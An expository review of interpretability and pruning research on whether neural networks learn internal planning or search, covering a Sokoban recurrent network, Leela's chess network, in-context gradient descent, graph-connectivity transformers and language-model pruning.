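A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of activations and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. The probe might also have computed the answer itself, so researchers often compare it with a probe given only the raw input.

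Interventions can show whether a network uses the information about a plan encoded in its activations. Researchers change the activations to encode a different plan and check whether the network acts on it. They can also delete the information, or replace the activations with those from another input, and see whether performance drops.

Improvement with extra thinking time is weaker evidence that a network searches. A chess program with a tree search plays better when it has longer to think, while a table of stored moves gives the same answer regardless. But extra time also helps a network that gradually improves a single answer without comparing it with others.

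Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions and search in roughly the narrow sense, though the candidates can be partial plans. By these definitions, a network can represent a plan and act on it without having searched.

### A Sokoban network that benefits from thinking time

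The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on levels with four boxes by rewarding them for progress. The training was "model-free", meaning the networks were not given a model of the game or a procedure for searching it.

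Their main network has three layers, each with its own weights, and runs through them three times before every move. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, so over a 30-move level information can pass through 270 layers, although the network stores weights for only three. According to the 2022 objection about computation, feedforward networks lack this kind of reuse.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and decided to measure what planning achieves instead of how it works. On new levels, their network did better than several whose architecture had planning machinery built in (percentage of levels solved):

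| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main recurrent network | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 14 | 96 |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, with built-in simulation | 21 | 84 |
| ATreeC, with a built-in tree | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network, with a built-in planning calculation | 12 | 56 |

The ResNet eventually came close to the main network's performance, so a network can play these levels well without recurrence. But the main network solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers forced it to wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from waiting.

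They also varied how much the network reused its weights. One version had nine separate layers that ran once per move, instead of three that ran three times. It learned more slowly at first, but after a billion steps it solved 94 per cent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 per cent for the main network. A version with a single layer that ran nine times did worse than either on the easier levels. Reuse seems to have made learning faster, but the extra weights of separate layers were worth having too. (Even the nine-layer version reused all its weights from one move to the next.)

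The nine-layer network solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes. A conventional tree search, guided by a smaller network, solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours. The nine-layer network was less reliable but at least twelve times as fast, as one would expect if training had done part of the search in advance.

### Reading and changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own copy of the main network and looked inside it for its plan. For every square, their probe predicts which way a box will next leave it, if one ever does. The probe correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

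The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a different direction for the box. On difficult levels, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The network seemed to resist directions that would obviously have trapped the box. On a more lenient test, which required only that at least one of the three alternative directions work without such a trap, the figure was 82.5 per cent. The same intervention on the player's direction worked 7.1 per cent of the time, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

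The player sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the loops give the network time to finish its plan. The plan's accuracy improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. Forcing the player to wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. Nobody programmed this delaying tactic, which presumably survived training because starting slightly late reduces the reward less than an irreversible mistake does.

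In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design at around the same time. Their probes had only 160 weights each and did far better than probes given the board but not the activations. They decoded the plan repeatedly as it formed and saw paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the network first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

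For their interventions, they built 400 simple levels with a short route and a long route. In half of the levels the routes were for the player, and in the other half they were for a box. They added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed the player, or a box, towards the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the network still solved the level but took the long route. As a comparison, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes (success rates in per cent):

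| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million steps of early training. It benefited reliably from thinking time only once the probes could decode its plan fairly well, which suggests that the gain comes from planning.

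The two groups interpreted similar findings differently. Bush and colleagues concluded that this network plans, meaning that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that theirs does not search, because they found no stored value for each plan and the levels where thinking time helped weren't the ones where A* had to examine the most positions. They had little confidence in this conclusion, since the network might search with a different heuristic.

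### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by some of the same researchers as the 2024 study, reconstructed much of the algorithm from the weights. Each of the three layers keeps 32 grids of activations, called channels, with one value for every square. In some channels, a high value means that a box on that square will move right. Other channels represent the remaining directions or the player's moves. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. Erasing what those 59 carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels cut it by 41.3 per cent.

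Suppose a box has to move right and down, and both orders are possible. The network first marks short path segments next to the box and the target. Small sets of weights, called kernels, then extend each segment one square at a time in the same direction, and weaker kernels let it turn a corner. Segments grow forward from the box and backward from the target until they meet. At first, "right then down" and "down then right" both exist as partial plans. But on the box's square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, so the slightly weaker one soon fades.

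Walls produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along a path that has hit a dead end. This weakens the path until an alternative can take over, which is a form of backtracking. When the researchers made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented backtracking in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for long-term plans and 48.9 per cent in channels for short-term ones.

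This counts as search in the broad sense, at least within Sokoban, because the same mechanism produces a plan for any arrangement of walls, boxes and targets. Moving a target gives it a new goal of the same kind, but nobody has shown that it can plan for any other kind of goal.

The network fits the narrow sense less well because it doesn't compare the lengths of the partial paths it holds at once. A shorter path usually wins because it joins up sooner. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two nearly finished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one.

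The paper nevertheless argues that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that this settles whether agentic ones exist. On this reading, the activations act as rough values for possible moves, with targets raising them and obstacles lowering them. These values differ from the training reward, which penalizes every step, because they don't represent path length. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether these activations qualify. The network is certainly much closer to that definition than a list of stored responses is.

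The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the network's channels, and they don't know how it decides when to switch from one box to another. Its plan sometimes changes after a tiny change that shouldn't matter, such as moving the player by one square. The planner probably works alongside several heuristics.

### How compact the Sokoban planner is

The network has 1.29 million parameters. A version with one recurrent layer instead of three has about 298,000 fewer, so each layer holds roughly 149,000 and the three together about 450,000. Another 800,000 or so belong to the final part, which turns the plan into a move. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a readout of just 135 parameters, which still chose the same move 77.9 per cent of the time. Most of the network's parameters are therefore outside the part that builds the plan, so the network's total size is a poor guide to the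 size of its planner.

The planner's basic rule is even smaller. A kernel that connects one channel to another has nine weights, which the network reuses at every square and on every pass. Without sharing across squares, it would need a separate copy for each one. This sharing also seems to help training, since a recurrent network without the grid structure solved only 74 per cent of levels in the 2019 experiments.

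Training didn't produce the most compact version, however. The network has 20 channels for box movements, although there are only four directions. Some of the extra channels keep later plans separate from immediate ones. Others speed up planning. A kernel can move information only one square at a time, but similar channels in several layers let a path grow by several squares per step. These channels use more parameters to save time, which fits Ivan Vendrov's view that computation matters more than length.

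The network trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but the rule also works on larger ones. With the small readout, the network could solve zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15. On larger levels, the signal faded before the paths could join. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 kept the signal strong enough for levels of up to 25 by 25, an adjustment that a stored list of responses would not allow.

How early the planner developed is relevant to the 2019 worry that a half-built search routine brings no benefit. The suppression between competing directions emerged between 10 and 19 million steps into a run of two billion, within the first 1 per cent. Four more networks with different starting points developed similar channels and kernels. A partly built planner may well have been useful, since a path that grows by only a few squares is enough when a box is close to its target.

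None of these studies tested whether a preference for simplicity produced the planner. Ordinary weight decay is unlikely to have favoured planning over stored responses, because Taufeeque and colleagues penalized large weights only in the output part of the network, and so weakly that they believed the penalty had essentially no effect. The cause could be some bias of gradient descent, the architecture's repeated local rules, or the fact that planning solves more levels.

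Both groups report that a feedforward ResNet trained on Sokoban also represents a plan that influences its moves, even though it can't carry a plan over from one move to the next. Weight reuse may make planning easier to learn, but the ResNet result suggests it isn't necessary for having an internal plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because a network can play well on pattern recognition alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess engine Leela with its usual tree search switched off. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers that treats each square of the board like a word in a sentence. Without the search, it is rated above 2600 on Lichess and is at least as strong as a well-known transformer trained on a chess engine's evaluations.

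Jenner and colleagues looked for chess positions where recognizing patterns wouldn't be enough to find the best move. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

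They tested this by slightly altering the position to change the best move, running the network on the altered position, and copying the resulting activations for one square into a run on the original. In a middle layer, doing this for the square of White's second move lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

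Transformers move information between positions through attention heads, each of which computes how much every position should draw on every other. In this network, one head often carries information from the square of White's second move back to the square of the first. Setting that connection to zero, out of roughly 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also predict White's second move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network had found a single best line.

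In 2022, critics of internal search predicted that a feedforward network would have to learn a repeated subroutine several times, and the same study supports this prediction. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow the knight's legal moves, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. These make up over a fifth of the network's 360 heads. The network seems to use them partly to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

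These results show that the network looks two of its own moves ahead, with the opponent's reply in between, but not that it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work, reporting that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several possible continuations, which would bring it closer to search in the narrow sense. How far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

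Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of puzzles makes look-ahead appear more common than it is in ordinary play. In 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest of their puzzles, so part of the mechanism may be a specialized routine for sacrifices.

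*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions the network seems to find at an earlier stage but doesn't play. It concludes that look-ahead still works in these cases, but learned priors, general expectations about which moves are good, override it. If so, a network can contain a working look-ahead mechanism even when heuristics determine its move, and its play alone would be a misleading guide to what it computes.

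Leela is also weak evidence for the claim that training favours search. Its network learned to match the moves chosen by a programmed tree search, so look-ahead may have formed because it helps to predict another search. Nobody tested whether simplicity played a part in this.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers trained on regression problems learn to run gradient descent on the examples in their input, and are therefore mesa-optimizers. This proposed form of internal optimization doesn't involve future moves.

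A small calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers xᵢ and yᵢ, and the task is to find a multiplier w so that w·xᵢ is close to yᵢ. If w starts at zero and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, one step of gradient descent with learning rate ε gives

w = ε · Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then ε · Σᵢ (xᵢ·x)·yᵢ. A simplified attention layer can compute this kind of sum. It multiplies x by each earlier input xᵢ, then adds up the outputs yᵢ, each weighted by the result. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives w = 1, two give 1.5 and three give 1.75, approaching the right answer of 2. In an ordinary transformer, each further step needs another layer with its own weights.

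Not everyone accepts that this is internal optimization in the sense that matters for safety, and the Sokoban researchers set it aside as not agentic. The single-step formula also describes a simple heuristic, "answer as in similar examples, in proportion to the similarity", so a network that uses it needn't represent any loss. Even with many steps, the network would improve one candidate without comparing several, so it would not be searching in the narrow sense. It does solve a class of problems, as the broad sense requires, but that class contains only regressions. Jenner and colleagues also point out that work of this kind uses networks trained specially on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve.

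### Mazes and graphs

Mazes were the original example of the compression argument, but studies of maze-solving networks have so far provided little evidence about it. Taufeeque and colleagues note that this work has often identified how networks represent positions or particular concepts, but less often how they represent a plan. They also cite Knutson and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that recurrent networks designed to solve larger problems by running for longer generalize poorly and don't implement a correct algorithm.

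Guez and colleagues trained networks to find a way around obstacles in a grid of 32 by 32 squares. After a million steps, a value iteration network, whose architecture suits this problem, solved 80 per cent of the grids. The recurrent network from the Sokoban experiments solved 30 per cent, and an ordinary convolutional network solved 3 per cent. After ten million steps, the figures were 97, 99 and 90 per cent respectively. The network with a built-in planning calculation therefore did much better early on, but the more flexible recurrent network caught up. Nobody looked inside these networks, so we don't know whether they plan.

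Path-finding in graphs has produced clearer results. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them, and the connectivity problem is to determine whether a chain of links leads from one node to another. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers on a practically unlimited supply of these problems and worked out the algorithm they learned. For each node, the transformer stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer enlarges all the sets at once by merging them, since if A's set contains B, A can also reach everything in B's set.

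Merging is efficient because the maximum path length each set covers can double at every layer, so ten layers could in principle handle paths of about a thousand links. This partly avoids the 2022 objection about computation, since the transformer explores paths in parallel instead of one after another, though it still has to learn the merging step separately for each layer.

The procedure works on any suitable graph and any pair of nodes, so it is search in the broad sense, though only for a limited class of problems. It is hardly search in the narrow sense, because it never scores complete paths or picks the best one.

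The transformers learned to search graphs only with the right training data, and they had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Neither adding parameters nor letting the transformer write out its exploration step by step solved this, even though writing out the steps should relax the limit on computation. So a network may fail to learn a search procedure even when it is short and fits within the network's layers.

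Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a possible reason in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem exactly if no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ links apart, which means 9 links for two layers and 27 for three. What it learns depends on how many of the training graphs are within this limit. Those that are push it towards the exact method, while the rest push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each node has, such as guessing that two well-connected nodes are probably connected to each other. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the limit from the training data, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact method.

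This result complicates the 2019 expectation that harder and more varied tasks will favour search. Harder tasks favoured the heuristic here, because the exact method didn't work on them within the available layers. Training seems to have favoured whichever method reduced the loss with the computation available. The result fits the 2022 objection better than it fits a general preference for short programs, although the experiment varied the data and didn't measure the simplicity of either solution.

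The type of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but struggled with graphs made of separate chains. The paper suggests that a transformer can give each node of a grid a position in a low-dimensional space and then compare positions. For example, if every link in a grid goes right or up, a node is reachable exactly when it is no further left and no lower than the starting point, so a transformer could find the answer with two comparisons, without tracing a path. Separate chains don't allow this shortcut. If this explanation is right, the transformers did well only on graphs where a compact heuristic could replace search.

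### Language models

Language models can learn heuristics even for arithmetic, which has short exact algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models they examined do sums with many narrow heuristics instead of one general procedure. In the same year, Zhou and colleagues found that pretrained models use Fourier features for addition, similar to the trigonometric method of the small network that learned to add modulo 113. Neither mechanism is a form of search, and the two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a model could combine Fourier features with many special rules.

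There is some evidence that language models look ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes by representing a word for the end of a line before it writes the words that lead up to it. Other researchers have found signs that language models anticipate later steps in simple block-stacking problems. Planning a rhyme is more than choosing one word at a time, but it is far from a general procedure that could serve any goal. It would be search in the narrow sense only if the model compares candidate words by how well they would work.

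The evidence for language models is also less complete than for Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* points out that the explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku come from measured effects on particular prompts and hold only for those prompts. The analysis of the Sokoban network's weights covers every input. A language model reuses its weights each time it writes another word, but within a single forward pass each layer has its own weights, as in Leela. The 2026 studies of reasoning text and of the recurrent model Huginn show models switching between approaches or answers, but they don't identify a mechanism inside the weights that generates and evaluates plans. None of this work tested whether simplicity was the cause. The Sokoban researchers still consider it an open question whether current AI agents internally optimize for a goal.

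## What pruning shows about which weights are needed

Researchers could measure the Sokoban network's planner because they had worked out what most of its channels do. Nobody has done this for a large language model, but anyone with access to a model's weights can delete some of them and test what the model can no longer do. If a compact general procedure sits inside a large body of stored knowledge, it should be possible to delete much of that knowledge without breaking the procedure.

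### Deleting a weight with and without retraining

There are two ways to test whether a network needs a weight. One is to delete it and leave all the others as they are. The other is to delete it and let the others adjust, usually through further training. The answers can differ a lot. Suppose a neuron adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 1. Both inputs average zero, with a mean square of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Deleting one weight changes the output by a mean squared error of 1. If the other weight then rises to 1.9, the error is only 0.19. The network uses both weights, but it could mostly do without one of them. (Conversely, a weight may be free to vary and still not be removable, as came up in the dispute of 2022.)

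A pruning method scores the weights to decide which to delete. The simplest score is a weight's size, which ignores the inputs. A weight of 3 on an input of about 0.1 contributes about 0.3 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 1 on an input of about 2 contributes about 2. Pruning by size would still delete the smaller weight. Wanda, one of the methods that *SlideSparse* (2026) reviews, corrects for this by also using the activations.

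Other scores estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight were deleted. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, multiply each weight by the slope of the loss along it. This takes little computation because they only have to calculate the slopes once. But slopes predict the rise poorly where the network already fits the data well. For example, if the loss is (w − 1)² and w = 1, the slope is zero, but deleting the weight raises the loss to 1. In a language model, their estimates correlated moderately with the true effects of deletion.

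A formula from 1993 uses the curvature of the loss as well. It scores the m-th weight, w, as

w² / (H⁻¹)ₘₘ

where H is the matrix of curvatures and (H⁻¹)ₘₘ is the m-th number on the diagonal of its inverse. If the loss is quadratic, this is exactly how much it rises once the other weights have adjusted as well as they can. For the neuron with two inputs, that diagonal number is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26, and the score is 0.19, the error that remained after the adjustment.

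### Small networks inside large ones

By 2018, researchers could remove over 90 per cent of the weights from some trained networks without losing accuracy, but the sparse networks that remained were hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to train them. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained the network again, repeating this cycle over many rounds.

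One of their networks had 266,000 weights and read handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. With 13.5 per cent, it was over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network. Its performance fell back to that of the full network only at 3.6 per cent, or about 9,600 weights. Three networks that classified colour photographs stayed above their original accuracy as long as more than 2 per cent of the weights remained.

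These subnetworks, which Frankle and Carbin called winning tickets, did far worse when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, without testing it, that training finds and trains a subset of weights that happen to have good starting values, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more such subsets. If so, training might reach a compact solution only by starting from a much larger network. All these networks were small, and six years later *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed scalability as an open issue.

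Retraining a large language model repeatedly takes an enormous amount of computation. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) instead pruned two models of about 175 billion parameters in a single pass, in less than four and a half hours. Their method goes through each layer's weights column by column, deletes those with low scores on the curvature formula, and changes the weights in later columns to compensate. It set 50 to 60 per cent of the weights to zero, over 100 billion of them, with a negligible rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When weights were pruned by size, accuracy was preserved only up to 10 per cent and collapsed beyond 30 per cent.

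The compensation can't be the whole reason for that difference. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* that Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged and still does better than pruning by size. So a better choice of which weights to remove also matters.

Removing 60 per cent of a model's weights shrinks it by a factor of 2.5. We can't tell from this, or from the factor of two that Ivan Vendrov gave for GPT-3, whether the model contains a search routine or a bundle of heuristics. The unneeded weights are also scattered, so a network may have many of them but few parts that can be removed whole. Frantar and Alistarh note that current methods can easily remove 90 per cent of the individual weights of ResNet50, an image network, but that it is hard to remove more than half of its columns, even with extensive retraining.

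### Reasoning models and experts

One-shot methods run the model on sample text to see what inputs each layer receives, so a weight's score depends on the sample. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) found that models that write out long reasoning often collapsed in accuracy at 40 to 50 per cent sparsity when the sample was generic text. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, accuracy fell to zero at 40 per cent. When the sample was the model's own reasoning, the model kept much of its accuracy. Whether a model needs a weight therefore depends partly on the inputs, and a sample of generic text misses weights that matter for reasoning.

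Better samples don't remove the limit. *OBC-Prune* (2026) pruned a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters at increasing levels of sparsity. With three existing ways of choosing the sample, accuracy dropped below 5 per cent between 60 and 70 per cent sparsity. With the paper's own method, it didn't drop that low until 80 per cent sparsity, but it was already down to about 6 per cent at 70.

Pruning may make a model's reasoning worse even when its accuracy on easier problems barely falls. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost only 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its average response grew from 386 to 799 tokens. On problems from AIME, a much harder competition, it lost 14 points.

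*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tracked the problems that a reasoning model had solved before pruning. The table gives the percentage with each outcome after pruning.

| Problems | Sparsity | Still correct | Reasoning never ended | Ended with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10 | 72 | 9 | 19 |
| AIME 2025 | 50 | 56 | 24 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10 | 81 | 3 | 16 |
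| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50 | 38 | 38 | 24 |
| MATH-500, hardest levels | 10 | 89 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH-500, hardest levels | 50 | 68 | 19 | 13 |

Some of the losses at 10 per cent may be chance, since a model that samples its words won't solve exactly the same problems every time. Most of the further losses at 50 per cent come from reasoning that never ends. On the programming problems, for instance, the share still correct fell by 43 points, and the share that never ended rose by 35. The models looped more as pruning increased, and at 70 per cent sparsity they went from making progress to looping three to six times as often as before pruning. A model that searches in its text has to abandon approaches and stop at the right times, and this ability seems more fragile than many of the individual steps.

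Another line of work removes whole modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers each contain several parallel subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *REAP the Experts* (2025) favours deleting experts over merging them. *DPMA* (2026) learns which experts to delete and which to merge, while the original weights stay frozen. With 75 per cent of the experts gone, it beat the best rival method on all four models, by up to 6.7 points. These scores come from multiple-choice questions, which don't require long answers, and the results for reasoning models suggest that damage would be easiest to miss on such tests.

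### Layers, single weights and bits

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) found that the later layers of language models contribute very little. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbours, except for the first and last layers. It found that nearly all layers seem to matter for the next token, but that the layers in the second half hardly depend on each other's results. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

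This matters for the 2022 argument about serial computation, because a model without such dependence in half its depth does less serial computation than it could. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across types of training and levels of task difficulty, though it reports that some of its measures are unstable.

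The later layers may be removable because the architecture makes them weak, whether or not the model has found a compact solution. *Void in Language Models* (2025) reports one explanation, in which a common way of normalizing the activations before each layer lets the values passed between layers grow exponentially with depth. Each later layer then adds relatively little and passes on its input almost unchanged.

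With retraining, models can lose even more layers, at least for undemanding tasks. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed the later layers of several models and trained the rest to turn text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the layers reduced performance only a little. The number of parameters left was a better predictor of the final loss than the percentage of layers kept, and performance always fell sharply when about one billion parameters remained.

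At the other extreme, Yu and colleagues reported that deleting a single well-chosen weight, which they called a "super weight", can ruin a language model with billions of weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that two models from the OLMo family depend on such weights, but found that not all modern models do. Size doesn't identify super weights, since deleting the largest weights had no effect. A single 16-bit number can't hold a procedure, so a super weight must matter because many other parts of the model rely on it. The damage from deleting a weight therefore doesn't measure how much information that weight contains.

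A related test is to store the weights less precisely, which Urdshals and colleagues used to measure complexity. Frantar and Alistarh deleted half the weights of OPT-175B and stored the rest in 4 bits each, again with a negligible rise in perplexity. This takes 3 bits per original weight instead of 16, counting an average of 2 bits for the stored values and 1 bit to record whether each weight was kept. The model shrinks by a factor of 5.3 in bits but only 2 in parameters, so the two counts are not interchangeable measures of simplicity.

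Both kinds of saving have limits. *SlideSparse* notes that language models tolerate 50 per cent sparsity when the zeros can fall anywhere, but often lose too much accuracy when two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, a pattern many chips can exploit. It cites concurrent work that sets only one weight in four to zero and restricts the rest to two values, so each group of four has 32 possible settings and takes 5 bits, or 1.25 bits per weight. Large language models also have a few features that are much more sensitive than the rest, so treating all weights alike is risky.

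### What fails first

Jin and colleagues tested whether pruning harms all abilities equally. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and gave them three kinds of task. The first required facts the model had learned in training. The second included a passage containing the answer, which in one dataset contradicted the facts. The third gave 32 examples of a made-up rule for classifying lists of four numbers, and the model had to apply the rule to a new list. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5 per cent of the original.

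| Task | Where the answer comes from | Sparsity (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Memory | 30 |
| WebQuestions | Memory | 40 |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Passage or memory | 50 |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Passage or memory | 60 |
| DisentQA, with false passages | Passage only | 70 |
| Linear rule | Examples | 60 |
| Rule from a small neural network | Examples | 60 |
| Decision tree | Examples | 70 |

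Pruning impaired the recall of facts first. Independently trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern. Accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by more than 5 per cent between the 30-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model was enough for questions that came with passages. Making the linear rule harder didn't change the result, so the ease of the tasks with examples isn't the only explanation.

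Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs parameters in proportion to the number of facts it stores, but that a smaller set, working as a "universal gradient descent module", is enough to learn any task from examples. This resembles the idea of a compact general procedure inside a large store of knowledge. They add that pruning could help locate the procedure, reviving a 1988 proposal to understand networks through the minimal rules that survive pruning.

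However, the pruned model is still large. At 60 per cent sparsity, a model of 33 billion parameters keeps about 13 billion. The experiment doesn't show how many of these the model uses to learn from examples, since most could serve other purposes. The procedure it uses to learn from them also need not be a search, just as label copying and ridge regression in small transformers are not.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, targeted memorised text directly. Their method relies on the difference between the curvature of the loss on one example and its average over many. Suppose 1,000 examples all use one direction in parameter space, and the curvature along it is 1 for each. Another direction matters for only one of the examples, a memorised passage, where the curvature is 100. The average curvature is then 1 in the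 shared direction and 0.1 in the other. Directions that look nearly flat on average may therefore hold things the model rarely uses.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. The model completed 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages word for word before the edit and 3.4 per cent afterwards. It kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score on logical reasoning, 93 to 99 per cent on questions with the source text supplied, 74 to 86 per cent on facts from memory, and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It fell by 78 per cent on the heads of companies, for example, but hardly changed on some of the most common kinds of fact.

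The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either way, a procedure that a network seldom uses, which could include a planner, can look like memorised material under this method.

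In an image network, the edit revealed a general method that memorised answers had hidden. The researchers had trained the network with random labels on 10 per cent of the images. It gave the true label for 10.5 per cent of those images before the edit and 66.5 per cent afterwards.

These results are good evidence that language models store memorised text and general reasoning in partly separate directions. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning part is compact, because the edit left 29 layers untouched. They also seem to conflict with the pruned reasoning model's 14-point drop on AIME. The length of the reasoning may explain some of the difference. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a chain of 50 steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but a chain of 1,000 succeeds only 37 per cent. Damage too small to notice in a short logic test could therefore ruin a long solution.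 Merullo and colleagues also mention that a cruder kind of edit can make models drop small words or write incoherently without affecting their benchmark scores.

### Skills that share neurons, and networks trained to be sparse

If each skill had its own neurons, one could extract a single skill from a large network by deleting the other neurons. Michaud and colleagues tried this with small networks that had learned two families of parity problems. Starting with the neurons that mattered least for one family, they deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little retraining. Often they could then restore some of the other skill too. The amount of overlap depended strongly on the network's random starting values. They could separate the skills by adding a step before the deletion, in which they trained the network only on the family they wanted to keep,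 with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. The unwanted skill then didn't return.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After a moderate amount of retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores. So with retraining, the skill may need only a large enough number of weights, not a particular set. They accept that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly.

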